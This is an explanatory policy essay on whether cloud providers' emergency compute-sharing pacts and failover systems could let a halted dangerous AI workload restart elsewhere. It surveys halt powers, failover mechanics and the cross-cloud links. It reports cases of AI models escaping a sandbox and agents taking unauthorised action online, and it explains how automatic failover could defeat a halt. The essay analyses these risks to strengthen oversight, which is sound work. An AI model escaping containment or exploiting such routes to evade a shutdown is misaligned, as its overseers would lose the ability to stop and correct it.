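# Could emergency compute-sharing pacts undermine the ability to halt dangerous AI workloads?

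## What a halt must achieve and what a compute-sharing pact would supply

An emergency compute-sharing pact is an advance agreement between cloud providers, which rent out computing power from their data centres, to run one another's customers' workloads when one of them fails. A workload is a computing job, which in artificial intelligence (AI) usually means training a model or serving a finished one to users. These pacts could undermine compute governance, the effort to steer AI development by controlling or monitoring chips and data centres. If a provider or government stops a workload because it is dangerous, another provider could restart it under the pact.

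Suppose a provider discovers that a customer's model has been breaking into other companies' systems, and shuts it down. The firms that use the model get the same error message they would get if a cooling pump had failed. The customer's monitoring software detects that the service is down. A second provider's machines then load a copy of the model and begin answering requests, under a standby arrangement that the two companies' engineers set up a year earlier. The model is running again within ten minutes, without anyone at the second provider making a decision.

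The reason a service is lost may hardly matter to the people who depend on it. After failures at Microsoft, Apple, banks, courts and airlines, Mir (2026) argued in *Outage Chaos*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that losing a vital service through an error can do the same harm as a government-ordered internet shutdown. That is a good argument for standby arrangements, but software that reacts to the loss of a service will also react to a deliberate stop unless someone has built in a way to distinguish it from a failure.

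### Outage, suspension and halt

An outage is an unintended loss of service. In 2023, water leaked into a Google data centre in the Paris region and a fire followed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Handling a Regional Outage* reports that the whole region was unreachable for around 14 hours. Google advised affected customers to "fail over to other zones". Failover means moving a service to standby machines when the first ones stop, often automatically. In an outage, everyone wants the service back immediately, and using someone else's machines to restore it doesn't affect anyone's safety.

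A suspension is a provider's decision to stop serving a customer, for any reason, including an unpaid bill. After new European Union sanctions against Russia in 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company with Russian ties, and restored its services days later, according to Lawfare. A suspended customer can regain service by settling the matter with the provider or by moving to another one, and the suspending provider generally has no say over where the customer goes.

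A halt occurs when a developer, provider, court or government deliberately stops a workload it judges dangerous or unlawful. The halt is meant to apply wherever the workload might run, and service should resume only when whoever imposed the halt, or a body with authority over them, lifts it.

In practice, a provider that intends a halt may achieve only a suspension if it cuts off a customer for dangerous use but tells nobody and has no authority beyond its own machines. To achieve more than a suspension, it needs at least a halt notice, a message to other providers that a named customer, model or workload is under a halt.

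Halting AI workloads became a pressing issue in the second half of 2026, partly because developers began pausing their own training. OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company tests it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). According to *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (Hürriyet Daily News), the company planned to pause reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for its latest deployment models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold with no set end date, while smaller runs continued. Soon afterwards, Anthropic temporarily stopped some of its reinforcement learning because agents in its test environments had taken unauthorised action on the internet (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent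 hacks*, 2026).

At the end of November, Anthropic also delayed pre-training, the first stage of building a model, for its next system. The earliest start is January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident had prompted the delay and called for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

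Some of the companies' own staff would go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November 2026 Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training of new models to stop entirely. The sources are unnamed, and the companies' replies were milder. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

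A compute-sharing pact matters most when the customer opposes the halt, or when a model acting against its developer's wishes has gained access to the developer's accounts. A developer that pauses its own run has no motive to look for another provider, though its standby software might still do so unless someone switches it off.

What a halt must cover depends on how far the danger has developed. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, set out the tools governments would need for a coordinated, worldwide halt, and argue that the same tools could be used to stop particular dangerous activities. They distinguish restrictions on training, inference (running a finished model) and post-training (further training that adapts a model after its first stage). If a dangerous model already exists, a ban on new training runs does little about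 it, so the halt must restrict inference. They also want a halt to be reversible once safety is assured, a condition that matters a good deal for compute-sharing pacts.

### What a stopped workload needs in order to resume

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Thousands of chips may work on a single training run for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at a time. They constantly exchange intermediate results, so they need very fast connections. Inference uses the finished weights to produce answers. Each copy of the model needs far fewer chips, and copies in different cities can run at the same time without exchanging data.

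A model's weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second could carry in about 80 seconds. A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run from which the run can resume. It contains the weights at that moment and the training method's running records, which can make it several times larger than the weights alone. Engineers save checkpoints often because some chips will fail in a run of that size, and without a recent checkpoint they would lose days of work.

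A stopped workload needs three things to start again:

- its saved state, meaning the weights or a checkpoint, with the software and data that go with them;
- enough suitable chips;
- permission to use those chips, in the form of an account, a contract and the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that open the account.

Which hardware is suitable depends on the workload. A modest cluster can be enough to serve a model, but a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips, and software written for one maker's chips may need changes before it runs well on another's. A halted chatbot could therefore reappear in minutes on spare machines that would be useless for resuming a halted training run.

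The workload needs its saved state, chips and permission to resume, so a halt that reliably withholds any one of them will hold. Saved state is the hardest to withhold. A provider can lock the copies in its own storage, but the customer decides how many data centres hold backups, according to *Cloud Reassurance* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. A careful customer will keep at least one copy with someone else. Barnett and colleagues warn that if the weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very difficult. An authority that intends to lift the halt later will also not order anyone to destroy the saved state, so the halt has to work through the chips and the permission.

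### What a pact would add

A pact would also mainly provide chips and permission. The requesting provider asks for help, and the receiving provider takes over the workload. The receiving provider would hold some machines in reserve or clear others of less urgent work, and it would agree beforehand to accept the requesting provider's customers without the usual formalities. The saved state would generally have to come from elsewhere, because a provider in a serious outage may be unable to send anything. If two providers agreed to copy their customers' data to each other continuously, their pact would supply chips, permission and saved state, and it would be the hardest kind to reconcile with a halt.

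Permission may be the more important of the two main things a pact supplies. Today, a customer that loses its only provider has to open an account elsewhere, sign a contract, show that it can pay and wait for an allocation of scarce chips. Those steps take time and give the new provider an occasion to ask why the customer is in a hurry. The provider might not ask, or might not get a true answer, so these steps are not a safeguard. But a pact would deliberately remove them, because its members are paying for speed.

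The receiving provider also could not count on recognising a dangerous workload by looking at it. Providers know some large customers' systems well because they helped to build them. Pendleton and colleagues found that providers see far less when a customer simply rents machines and storage for itself, and must rely on information such as billing data and network traffic patterns. A receiving provider would see even less at first because it would have no history with the customer. It would depend on what the requesting provider told it, and on whether the pact obliged that provider to say why the workload had stopped.

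Many customers already protect themselves without a pact between providers, by holding contracts with several at once. Such a customer has its own account and credentials at the second provider, which has had the chance to vet it and can refuse or suspend it under its own terms. If one provider cuts the customer off, it can move to another without anyone's help, provided it has reserved enough chips or can get them. A pact would change little for that customer beyond the supply of chips in a shortage. It would make more difference to a customer with a single provider, which would gain access to a second without having negotiated for it. Any estimate of the harm a pact might do to a halt has to exclude the harm customers could already do by switching providers on their own.

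### Whether such pacts exist

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud providers, appear to have no public standing agreement to lend one another emergency capacity. Ellis (2022), an analyst at the research firm Forrester, wrote in *Reality Check* that there were no formal agreements under which one provider handles failover for another, and he doubted that there would be. Unlike power grids, which have standardised voltage, phase and current, clouds sell similar services that work differently, so translating an application's code or database from one to another during an emergency is likely to introduce errors. This incompatibility is a serious obstacle for a bank's payment system, which may depend on dozens of a provider's special services, but probably a smaller one for a model server, which needs little more than weights, chips and fairly standard software.

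The January 2024 study by Pendleton and colleagues, in which the large providers took part, still listed reserve capacity and failover arrangements among the tasks for the following two years or more. It also noted commercial, political and operational barriers to cooperation between providers in emergencies. American law puts no pressure on them to cooperate either. According to ProMarket, cloud providers, unlike telecommunications companies, do not have to keep backup power or report outages.

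Amazon's cloud now has private network connections to Google's (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and Microsoft's (Woollacott, *Multi-cloud with AWS and Azure just got a whole lot easier*, 2026). Customers use them to link their own accounts in two clouds, but neither connection commits one provider to lend machines to another. Among the largest clouds, then, the compute-sharing pact is still a proposal whose terms are open.

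Something closer to a pact exists in Europe. In November 2025 Delos Cloud, a German subsidiary of the software company SAP, made two agreements, which SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025) summarises. In one, Delos Cloud and the French cloud provider Bleu promise to help each other in crises such as military conflict or large cyberattacks. Techzine describes joint work on detecting, analysing and recovering from incidents. ITdaily's *Microsoft Makes a Pact with SAP* adds that the companies want to use each other's infrastructure, which would make this a real compute-sharing pact. Other reports mention only technical and operational support, so it is uncertain whether either company has promised the other the use of its machines.

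The agreement with Microsoft has a more awkward trigger, which is a non-European government restricting Microsoft's services to certain European customers. Delos may then serve those customers and gains the legal right to use the Microsoft code it needs to do so, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running*. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) describes the beneficiaries as government clients of Delos, which was still under construction at the time. By April 2026, two Microsoft executives listed the partnership among the company's completed steps in *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), along with a binding promise to European governments to contest in court any government's order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. Fortune reported when Microsoft first made the promise that, if the company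 were losing in court, European partners would be able to use code it had stored in Switzerland.

So the closest existing arrangement to a compute-sharing pact takes effect when a government deliberately orders a stop. It is meant to protect European institutions that fear losing their email and files to American sanctions, not to keep dangerous AI running. That fear grew after the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft account, although Microsoft later said that it had never formally suspended service. Companies also sell this protection directly to customers. In April 2026, four European firms launched a recovery package that promises to keep an organisation running through catastrophes. Tech.eu's *Europe builds its first “kill-switch proof” cloud recovery stack* (2026) lists "a potential foreign vendor kill-switch" among those catastrophes.

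Data centre staff would see little difference between an American order to stop serving a dangerous model to a European ministry and a sanctions order against that ministry. Whether the agreement between Delos and Microsoft would apply depends on how it defines a restriction. The ministry might well want protection from the sanctions order but still want the order against the model to take effect. To tell the two apart, it would have to ask who gave the order, on what grounds and with what authority over machines in Europe.

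## Who can order an AI workload stopped, and how far the order reaches

An order to stop a workload binds only those the issuer has authority over. In a compute-sharing pact, the most important company to reach is the receiving provider, which has broken no rule, has no dispute with the customer and has promised to help. For every power and proposal, it therefore matters who gives the order, who must obey it, and whether it binds a receiving provider that has done nothing wrong. Under the rules in force in December 2026, it usually does not bind that provider.

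### Providers' terms of service

Cloud providers can act fastest because their contracts let them suspend customers without approval from a judge or regulator. Amazon's standard customer agreement allows it to suspend an account as soon as it gives notice, if it decides the customer's use is a security risk to its services or to anyone else. Other large providers reserve similar rights, and Microsoft relied on its terms in 2025 when it disabled some services for an Israeli military unit. A provider that sees a customer's model attacking other companies can stop it within minutes.

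A provider's suspension of a workload puts no duty on any other provider. Amazon's standard agreement doesn't require it to warn other providers, and Amazon's lawyers might advise against doing so, since a customer wrongly named as dangerous could sue. A pact is a contract, so its members could agree to honour one another's suspensions. Without such a clause, a member that had promised to help would have no duty to refuse a workload another member had suspended.

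### The American order of June 2026

Governments can reach further, and the United States has already stopped two leading models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

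Although the order was not a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, Anthropic concluded that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. They were offline by 10:36 that evening, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

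A letter stopped two models worldwide within about five hours because the developer obeyed it, and the government reversed the halt 18 days later. Anthropic sells its models both directly and through other companies' clouds, but a developer that controls its weights can withdraw a model from all of these channels at once, without any provider having to know about the order or agree with it.

The order would have been weaker against a developer that refused, or against a copy of the weights held by someone else. A Commerce Department letter restricting exports binds the company that receives it. In August 2022, for example, the department told Nvidia by letter that it needed licences to sell certain chips to China. The department issued a rule for the whole industry that October.

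One provision of American export rules could cover a second provider. It forbids anyone to store, use or service a controlled item knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. If it applies to models that people use remotely, which lawyers could dispute, a second provider that knew of the June order would have taken a legal risk by serving either model to foreigners. A provider whose software took over automatically could argue that it hadn't known. A halt notice would therefore have legal as well as practical value, because a provider that had received one could no longer make that argument.

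*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic objected to the procedure but told AP that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The European power to withdraw a model

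The European Union has such a process on paper. Its AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act calls the companies that develop these models "providers", a term that doesn't include cloud providers that only host them.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties under the Act, or to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It may also ask for steps to reduce a risk if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the Union. Before making any request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make promises offered there binding.

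A developer that ignores a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares developers' binding promises to those in EU competition cases, where a company offers remedies and the Commission closes the investigation without finding an infringement. He also says the office has too few staff for its task, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

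These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

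The first real test came in October, when the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites Euronews for this and adds that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. By early December the Commission had publicly threatened a recall but doesn't appear to have ordered one.

If it did, the developer would have to stop supplying the model in the EU through every cloud it used. A compute-sharing pact would make little difference if the developer complied. But Article 93 doesn't mention cloud hosts. If a thief had the weights, or a customer had its own copy, the article wouldn't require a receiving provider to refuse the workload.

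The power also covers only the European market, so a data centre in Virginia could go on serving American users. Its strongest measures deal with making a model available to others, a description that fits poorly with a training run or a model used only within a company. Most of the halts that developers imposed on themselves in the second half of 2026 were of training.

### What California and New York require

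Neither of the two best-known American state laws on advanced AI authorizes a shutdown. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

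New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar design and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments the governor negotiated appear to have removed that ban and brought the text close to California's.

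Both laws place duties on developers and require nothing of a cloud provider that takes over a workload. They could still help a halt indirectly, because a developer that has lost control of a model must tell a public office within days or hours, and that office could warn cloud providers. But neither law requires the office to do so, and both deadlines are far too long for a standby system that reacts in minutes.

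### The right to leave a provider

European law also gives cloud customers a right that works against a halt. The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, aims to stop cloud providers from locking in their customers. A customer can start moving to another provider with no more than two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, and it must help and keep the service running during that time. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the switch. If the customer rents basic infrastructure, such as machines and storage, the old provider must also take reasonable measures to help the customer get equivalent results at the new one.

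The Data Act's switching duty falls on the provider that the customer is leaving. No other provider has to accept the customer, and switching takes weeks, which is too slow for failover. The Act affects a halt mainly through the workload's saved state, because a customer can demand the return of the data it stored, which would presumably include the weights of its own models. Legislators wrote the switching rules to prevent lock-in and made no exception for a workload that a provider has stopped as dangerous.

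If a provider halts a model under its terms of service and keeps the weights locked in its storage, the customer could invoke the Data Act to get them back and run them elsewhere. The provider would have a much stronger reason to refuse if a public authority had ordered the halt, so who orders it matters even before a second provider is involved.

### Governing through cloud providers

The laws described so far deal mainly with developers. In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud providers verify the identity of customers who use enough computing power to build the most advanced models, as banks verify theirs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, expanded this approach into a proposal for governments to regulate AI through cloud providers. Developers of the most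 advanced models depend on a few large providers, which already know who pays them and how many chips each customer uses. Under the proposal, these providers would secure models and infrastructure, keep records that governments can consult, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules by refusing or withdrawing service.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The rule rested on a 2021 executive order about malicious cyber activity and President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

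One part of the proposal would have let the commerce secretary forbid American providers to open or maintain accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a particular country, or set conditions on those accounts. A ban would have applied to every American provider, even one that had never dealt with the customer, so a provider receiving a workload under a pact would have had to check for a ban before accepting it. But the power covered only foreign customers and could not have stopped an American company's model. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office.

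California came closer to a general shutdown duty. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly. It would also have placed a separate duty on anyone operating a large computing cluster, defined as connected machines able to perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The bill covered newly trained models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

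Before a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run its models.

Those duties would have applied separately to every operator, including one that received a workload from a failed competitor. They might have slowed a transfer, since the receiving operator would have had to make its own checks first. But the bill didn't specify when an operator had to use its shutdown ability, or who could order it to. If a model halted elsewhere had started up on an operator's machines, the operator could have knowingly left it running without breaking any rule.

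The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against a developer or operator that violated the bill. In American federal courts, an injunction binds the parties it names and anyone who has received notice of it and acts in concert with them. State courts follow similar principles. A receiving provider that restarted a workload it knew was under an injunction might therefore be in contempt of court. As with the export rules, its liability would depend heavily on what it knew.

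Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out SB 1047's duties on computing clusters.

### Whether providers should police their customers

Many people object to giving cloud providers these tasks at all. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has long argued that companies deep in the internet's infrastructure should not police what people do with it, because their decisions are blunt and hard to appeal. A provider that cuts off one customer's account may take down thousands of lawful users along with one unlawful one. Customers also trust providers with trade secrets and personal data, and some would leave if they thought their provider was reading them. The European Union's Digital Services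 Act reflects part of this concern, since it forbids member states to impose on hosting companies a general obligation to monitor what they store.

Heim and colleagues reply that providers could do much of the work with information they already have, such as billing records and the number of chips in use, without reading customers' data. This addresses the worry about privacy better than the one about private power, because a provider could still misjudge a customer from its chip usage, and the customer might have nowhere to appeal.

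A cloud provider can obey an order to halt a specific workload without policing its customers in general. Sanctions already work this way. The government publishes a list, and every bank must refuse the people on it, including banks that have never dealt with them. American cloud providers must obey the same lists, which are the clearest existing example of an order that binds a second provider. However, the lists name people and organisations, not models or workloads, and the main law behind them requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad.

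*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests tying cloud providers' identity checks to these lists. It cites the $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its customer checks as proof that governments can enforce such duties. But banks that fear such large fines also turn away lawful customers who look risky. Cloud providers would have less reason to do the same if they had to obey halt notices about named workloads than if they had to detect dangerous workloads unaided. Customers whose workloads were wrongly halted would still need a way to appeal, which Anthropic also raised when it complained about the June order and asked for a fair process.

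### Proposals for a wider halt

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because the ban would apply to a system on anyone's machines, a second American provider would have less excuse for running it than if an order covered only one developer. The provider would still need to know that the workload it had received was a banned model.

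Research proposals cover the machines in more detail. Barnett and colleagues list measures that a data centre could apply, including switches that disable chips, limits on the connections between chips, and methods of classifying workloads from outside measurements. They see no technological hurdle to data-centre controls or regular inspections. Controls built into the chips are much further off and have no working prototypes.

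Their appendix on emergencies is more relevant to compute-sharing pacts. The first step is to find the hardware on which a rogue AI is running, for instance by tracing its internet address. The next is to stop it from spreading, and they suggest strict identity checks at the services it might use, such as cloud providers. They consider shutting the system down relatively straightforward if it has stayed within data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down, and they name shutting down parts of the electrical grid as an option for research.

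These measures are designed for a rogue system that has to get past a provider's defences. Barnett and colleagues do not discuss failover between providers, in which a second provider would itself load the model, as it had agreed to do. Strict identity checks would help little if the pact waived them in an emergency, or if they correctly identified the customer as a well-known company.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" for training runs above a set amount of computation. Cloud providers would have to verify the identity of customers who exceed that threshold, record what they intend to do, log their use and refuse anyone they couldn't verify. A government or international body would set the rules for every large provider, so a workload that moved to a second provider would face the same rules there. The rules don't specifically address customers who arrive by failover. They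 would also miss many of the workloads that could move most easily, because a customer serving a finished model might never reach the threshold.

Offline licensing is one of two technical mechanisms in the paper that would work without the receiving provider's cooperation. Each chip could perform only a fixed amount of computation before its owner had to obtain a new licence from an authority. Manufacturers could introduce a simple version through updates to existing chips, though a well-resourced owner might tamper with it. The authority could stop a data centre's chips by refusing new licences, but it couldn't stop only one workload. If it let the first provider's licences lapse, the workload could move to the receiving provider, whose chips would still be licensed. To prevent that, the authority would have to stop the receiving provider's chips too, which would also halt its other customers'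 workloads.

Model locking comes closer to a halt that applies wherever the workload moves. Special chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and only authorised chips could decrypt and run them, using a key controlled by an oversight body. A provider that received the weights without the key could not run the model. The mechanism needs new hardware and perhaps one to five years of research. It also works best before the key is first released. If the oversight body had already given the key to several providers so that they could back one another up, it would have to take the key back from all of them to halt the model, or design keys that expire.

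The legal authority for a wider halt is also unsettled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI worldwide. One of its research questions is whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under what legal powers. The June 2026 order answers a small part of that question. The administration used export law to stop two released models, against a company that complied, but it did not have to stop a training run or act against a developer that refused.

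They also ask who would be in the chain of command for a shutdown, and whether there are several independent ways to switch off a data centre in case one fails. For a workload covered by a pact, the chain of command would have to include the receiving provider, because even several ways of shutting down the first data centre would achieve little if nobody had authority over the receiving provider's.

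## Failover between clouds: the AWS–Google link and the Gulf data centre strikes

Engineers design failover to act faster than people can, so standby software can restart a halted workload at the receiving provider before anyone with authority over that provider has heard of the halt. How easily failover would defeat a halt depends on what the customer has prepared at the second site and who owns that site.

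### How failover works

A company that serves a model from one data centre and keeps a second in reserve does most of the failover work long before anything breaks, starting with copying its data to the second site, called replication. A database that changes every second needs continuous copying, and the second site may still lack the last few seconds of changes when the first fails. A trained model's weights don't change, so they need to be copied only once. For a training run, engineers can copy each checkpoint as they save it. If they save one every hour, a failure can lose them roughly an hour of training.

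The company also needs machines at the second site. The cheapest arrangement is a cold standby, where the machines are off or the company hasn't rented them yet. Starting them can take hours, and the company can't get them if other customers have taken them first. In a warm standby, a few machines already run the software, and the company adds more in an emergency. The most expensive arrangement is to run both sites all the time and split the users between them. If one site fails, the company only has to send its users to the other. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so few companies are likely to keep thousands idle for emergencies.

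The software at the second site needs credentials that work there. If another provider owns the site, the first provider's passwords and keys won't work, so the company needs an account with the second provider. It must also store its encryption keys outside the first provider, or it may be unable to open its backup.

The last two steps happen during the failure. A health check, a program that sends the service regular test requests, detects the failure, and other software then redirects users. Amazon's Route 53, which directs internet traffic to the right machines, sends a test request every 30 seconds by default and treats a site as down after three failures in a row. It then gives visitors the second site's address. Some visitors' devices keep using the old address until their stored copy expires, often after about a minute. With a warm standby, the whole process can take a few minutes,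 and nobody has to approve it.

### Why a halt can trigger failover

A health check detects that a service has stopped answering properly, but not why. Route 53 counts a web server as healthy if it answers within a few seconds with a code in the 200s or 300s, which mean success or redirection. A broken server might send code 503, "service unavailable", or nothing, while a server whose owner has blocked the customer might send code 403, "forbidden". Route 53 counts all of these as failures, so it would redirect a halted model's users just as it would after a fire.

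Since 2016, web standards have included a code for some deliberate stops: 451, "unavailable for legal reasons". A server that sends it should also explain who demanded the block and under what law. A company could program its standby software to stay off when it receives this code. But Route 53's ordinary check would count the code as another failure, and a customer that opposed the halt would have no reason to program anything different. The code can therefore prevent a willing customer from restarting a workload by accident, but if the customer is unwilling, the receiving provider has to check whether the workload was deliberately halted.

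Training runs have a similar problem. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, but its engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. Software dealt with the rest, usually by restarting the run from a checkpoint. If a provider tried to halt such a run by switching off some of the machines, the software might treat them as broken and continue on spares. Someone would also have to stop the managing software for the halt to last.

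Organisations have their own reasons to require human approval for a failover, because standby systems can also cause outages. On 13 November 2026, an outage at Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software, affected more than 10,000 companies. According to *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026), the cause was an unintended connection between Workday's disaster-recovery environment and its live databases. A person who approves failovers to prevent such outages could also check whether the first site had stopped by accident.

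### How long copying takes

A 100-gigabit-per-second connection can carry a trillion-weight model, stored at one byte per weight, in 80 seconds. With Adam, a widely used training method, the model's training checkpoint commonly stores 14 bytes per weight: two for the weight in the form the chips normally use, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that Adam uses to choose the next adjustment. The checkpoint is then 14 terabytes and takes about 19 minutes to send over the same connection.

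The times below assume that the transfer fills the connection and that storage at both ends can keep up.

| Connection speed | Weights (1 terabyte) | Checkpoint (14 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 megabits per second | 4 hours 27 minutes | 2 days 14 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 31 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 19 minutes |
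| 3.2 terabits per second | 2.5 seconds | 35 seconds |

Customers can buy connections in the upper part of this range. Microsoft promises up to 100 gigabits per second on its private link with Amazon once the link leaves preview, and Google Cloud offers up to 3.2 terabits per second in a single private connection. Amazon charges $12.33 an hour for a private 10-gigabit connection to Google's cloud in its cheapest price band, with no extra charge per gigabyte, according to webhosting.today (2026). At that rate, moving the weights would cost less than $3 and moving the checkpoint about $38, apart from any charges on Google's side.

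Copying is therefore rarely the obstacle, although a customer that waits until its provider has stopped it may be locked out of its storage. Finding enough chips can be much harder, depending on the workload. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the example model's weights. An operator would probably use two, to leave room for the data the model needs while it answers. If the model is dangerous because it can break into computer systems, one copy on 16 rented chips might be enough to do harm. Restoring full service for a chatbot with millions of users could require thousands of chips.

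A shortage of chips slows a large training run. A run that would take two months on 10,000 chips would take at least 20 months on 1,000. A shortage therefore gives fairly good protection against an unauthorised restart of a large training run, but very little against someone starting a single copy of a finished model.

### The private link between Amazon's cloud and Google's

On 20 October 2025, a failure at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted thousands of websites and services, including Snapchat and Reddit. It cost customers an estimated $500 million to $650 million, according to ChannelNews' *Google, AWS Announce Cross-Cloud Network For Emergencies*. Google's cloud had failed that June, affecting OpenAI, Shopify and Spotify, among others. On 30 November, AWS (2025) announced a private network link to Google's cloud, with Microsoft's Azure to follow in 2026.

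ChannelNews presented the link as a way to switch clouds during an outage. Google described it more broadly, as a way to help customers build applications that use both clouds. Google cited a survey in which 82 percent of respondents expected AI services to increase demand for networks between clouds, partly because specialised AI chips are scarce. A customer that used the link every day to send data to whichever cloud had chips available would already have much of what it needed for failover.

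The link connects a customer's private network in Amazon's cloud to their private network in Google's. Data travels over the two companies' own lines rather than the public internet. Each connection runs through at least two buildings, so losing one building doesn't cut the connection. At its full launch in April 2026, the link served five pairs of neighbouring regions, in Northern Virginia, California, Oregon, London and Frankfurt, according to AWS.

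The customer orders the connection from one provider, chooses its capacity and receives an activation key. The customer then uses the key to approve the connection in its account with the other provider. Setup now takes minutes instead of weeks or months. AWS (2026) also offers each customer one free local connection of 500 megabits per second in each region, which would be enough to transfer the example model's weights overnight.

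Other clouds have since joined. Oracle's link to Amazon was in full operation by 31 August 2026, when AWS opened a public preview of its link to Azure in four regions (AWS, 2026). ServerNews' *Google добавила в Cross-Cloud Interconnect поддержку Microsoft Azure* (2026) reports that Google opened a preview of its own link to Azure in three regions in November. Each of the three largest clouds thus has a link to the other two, at least in preview. Google also plans a link to CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips.

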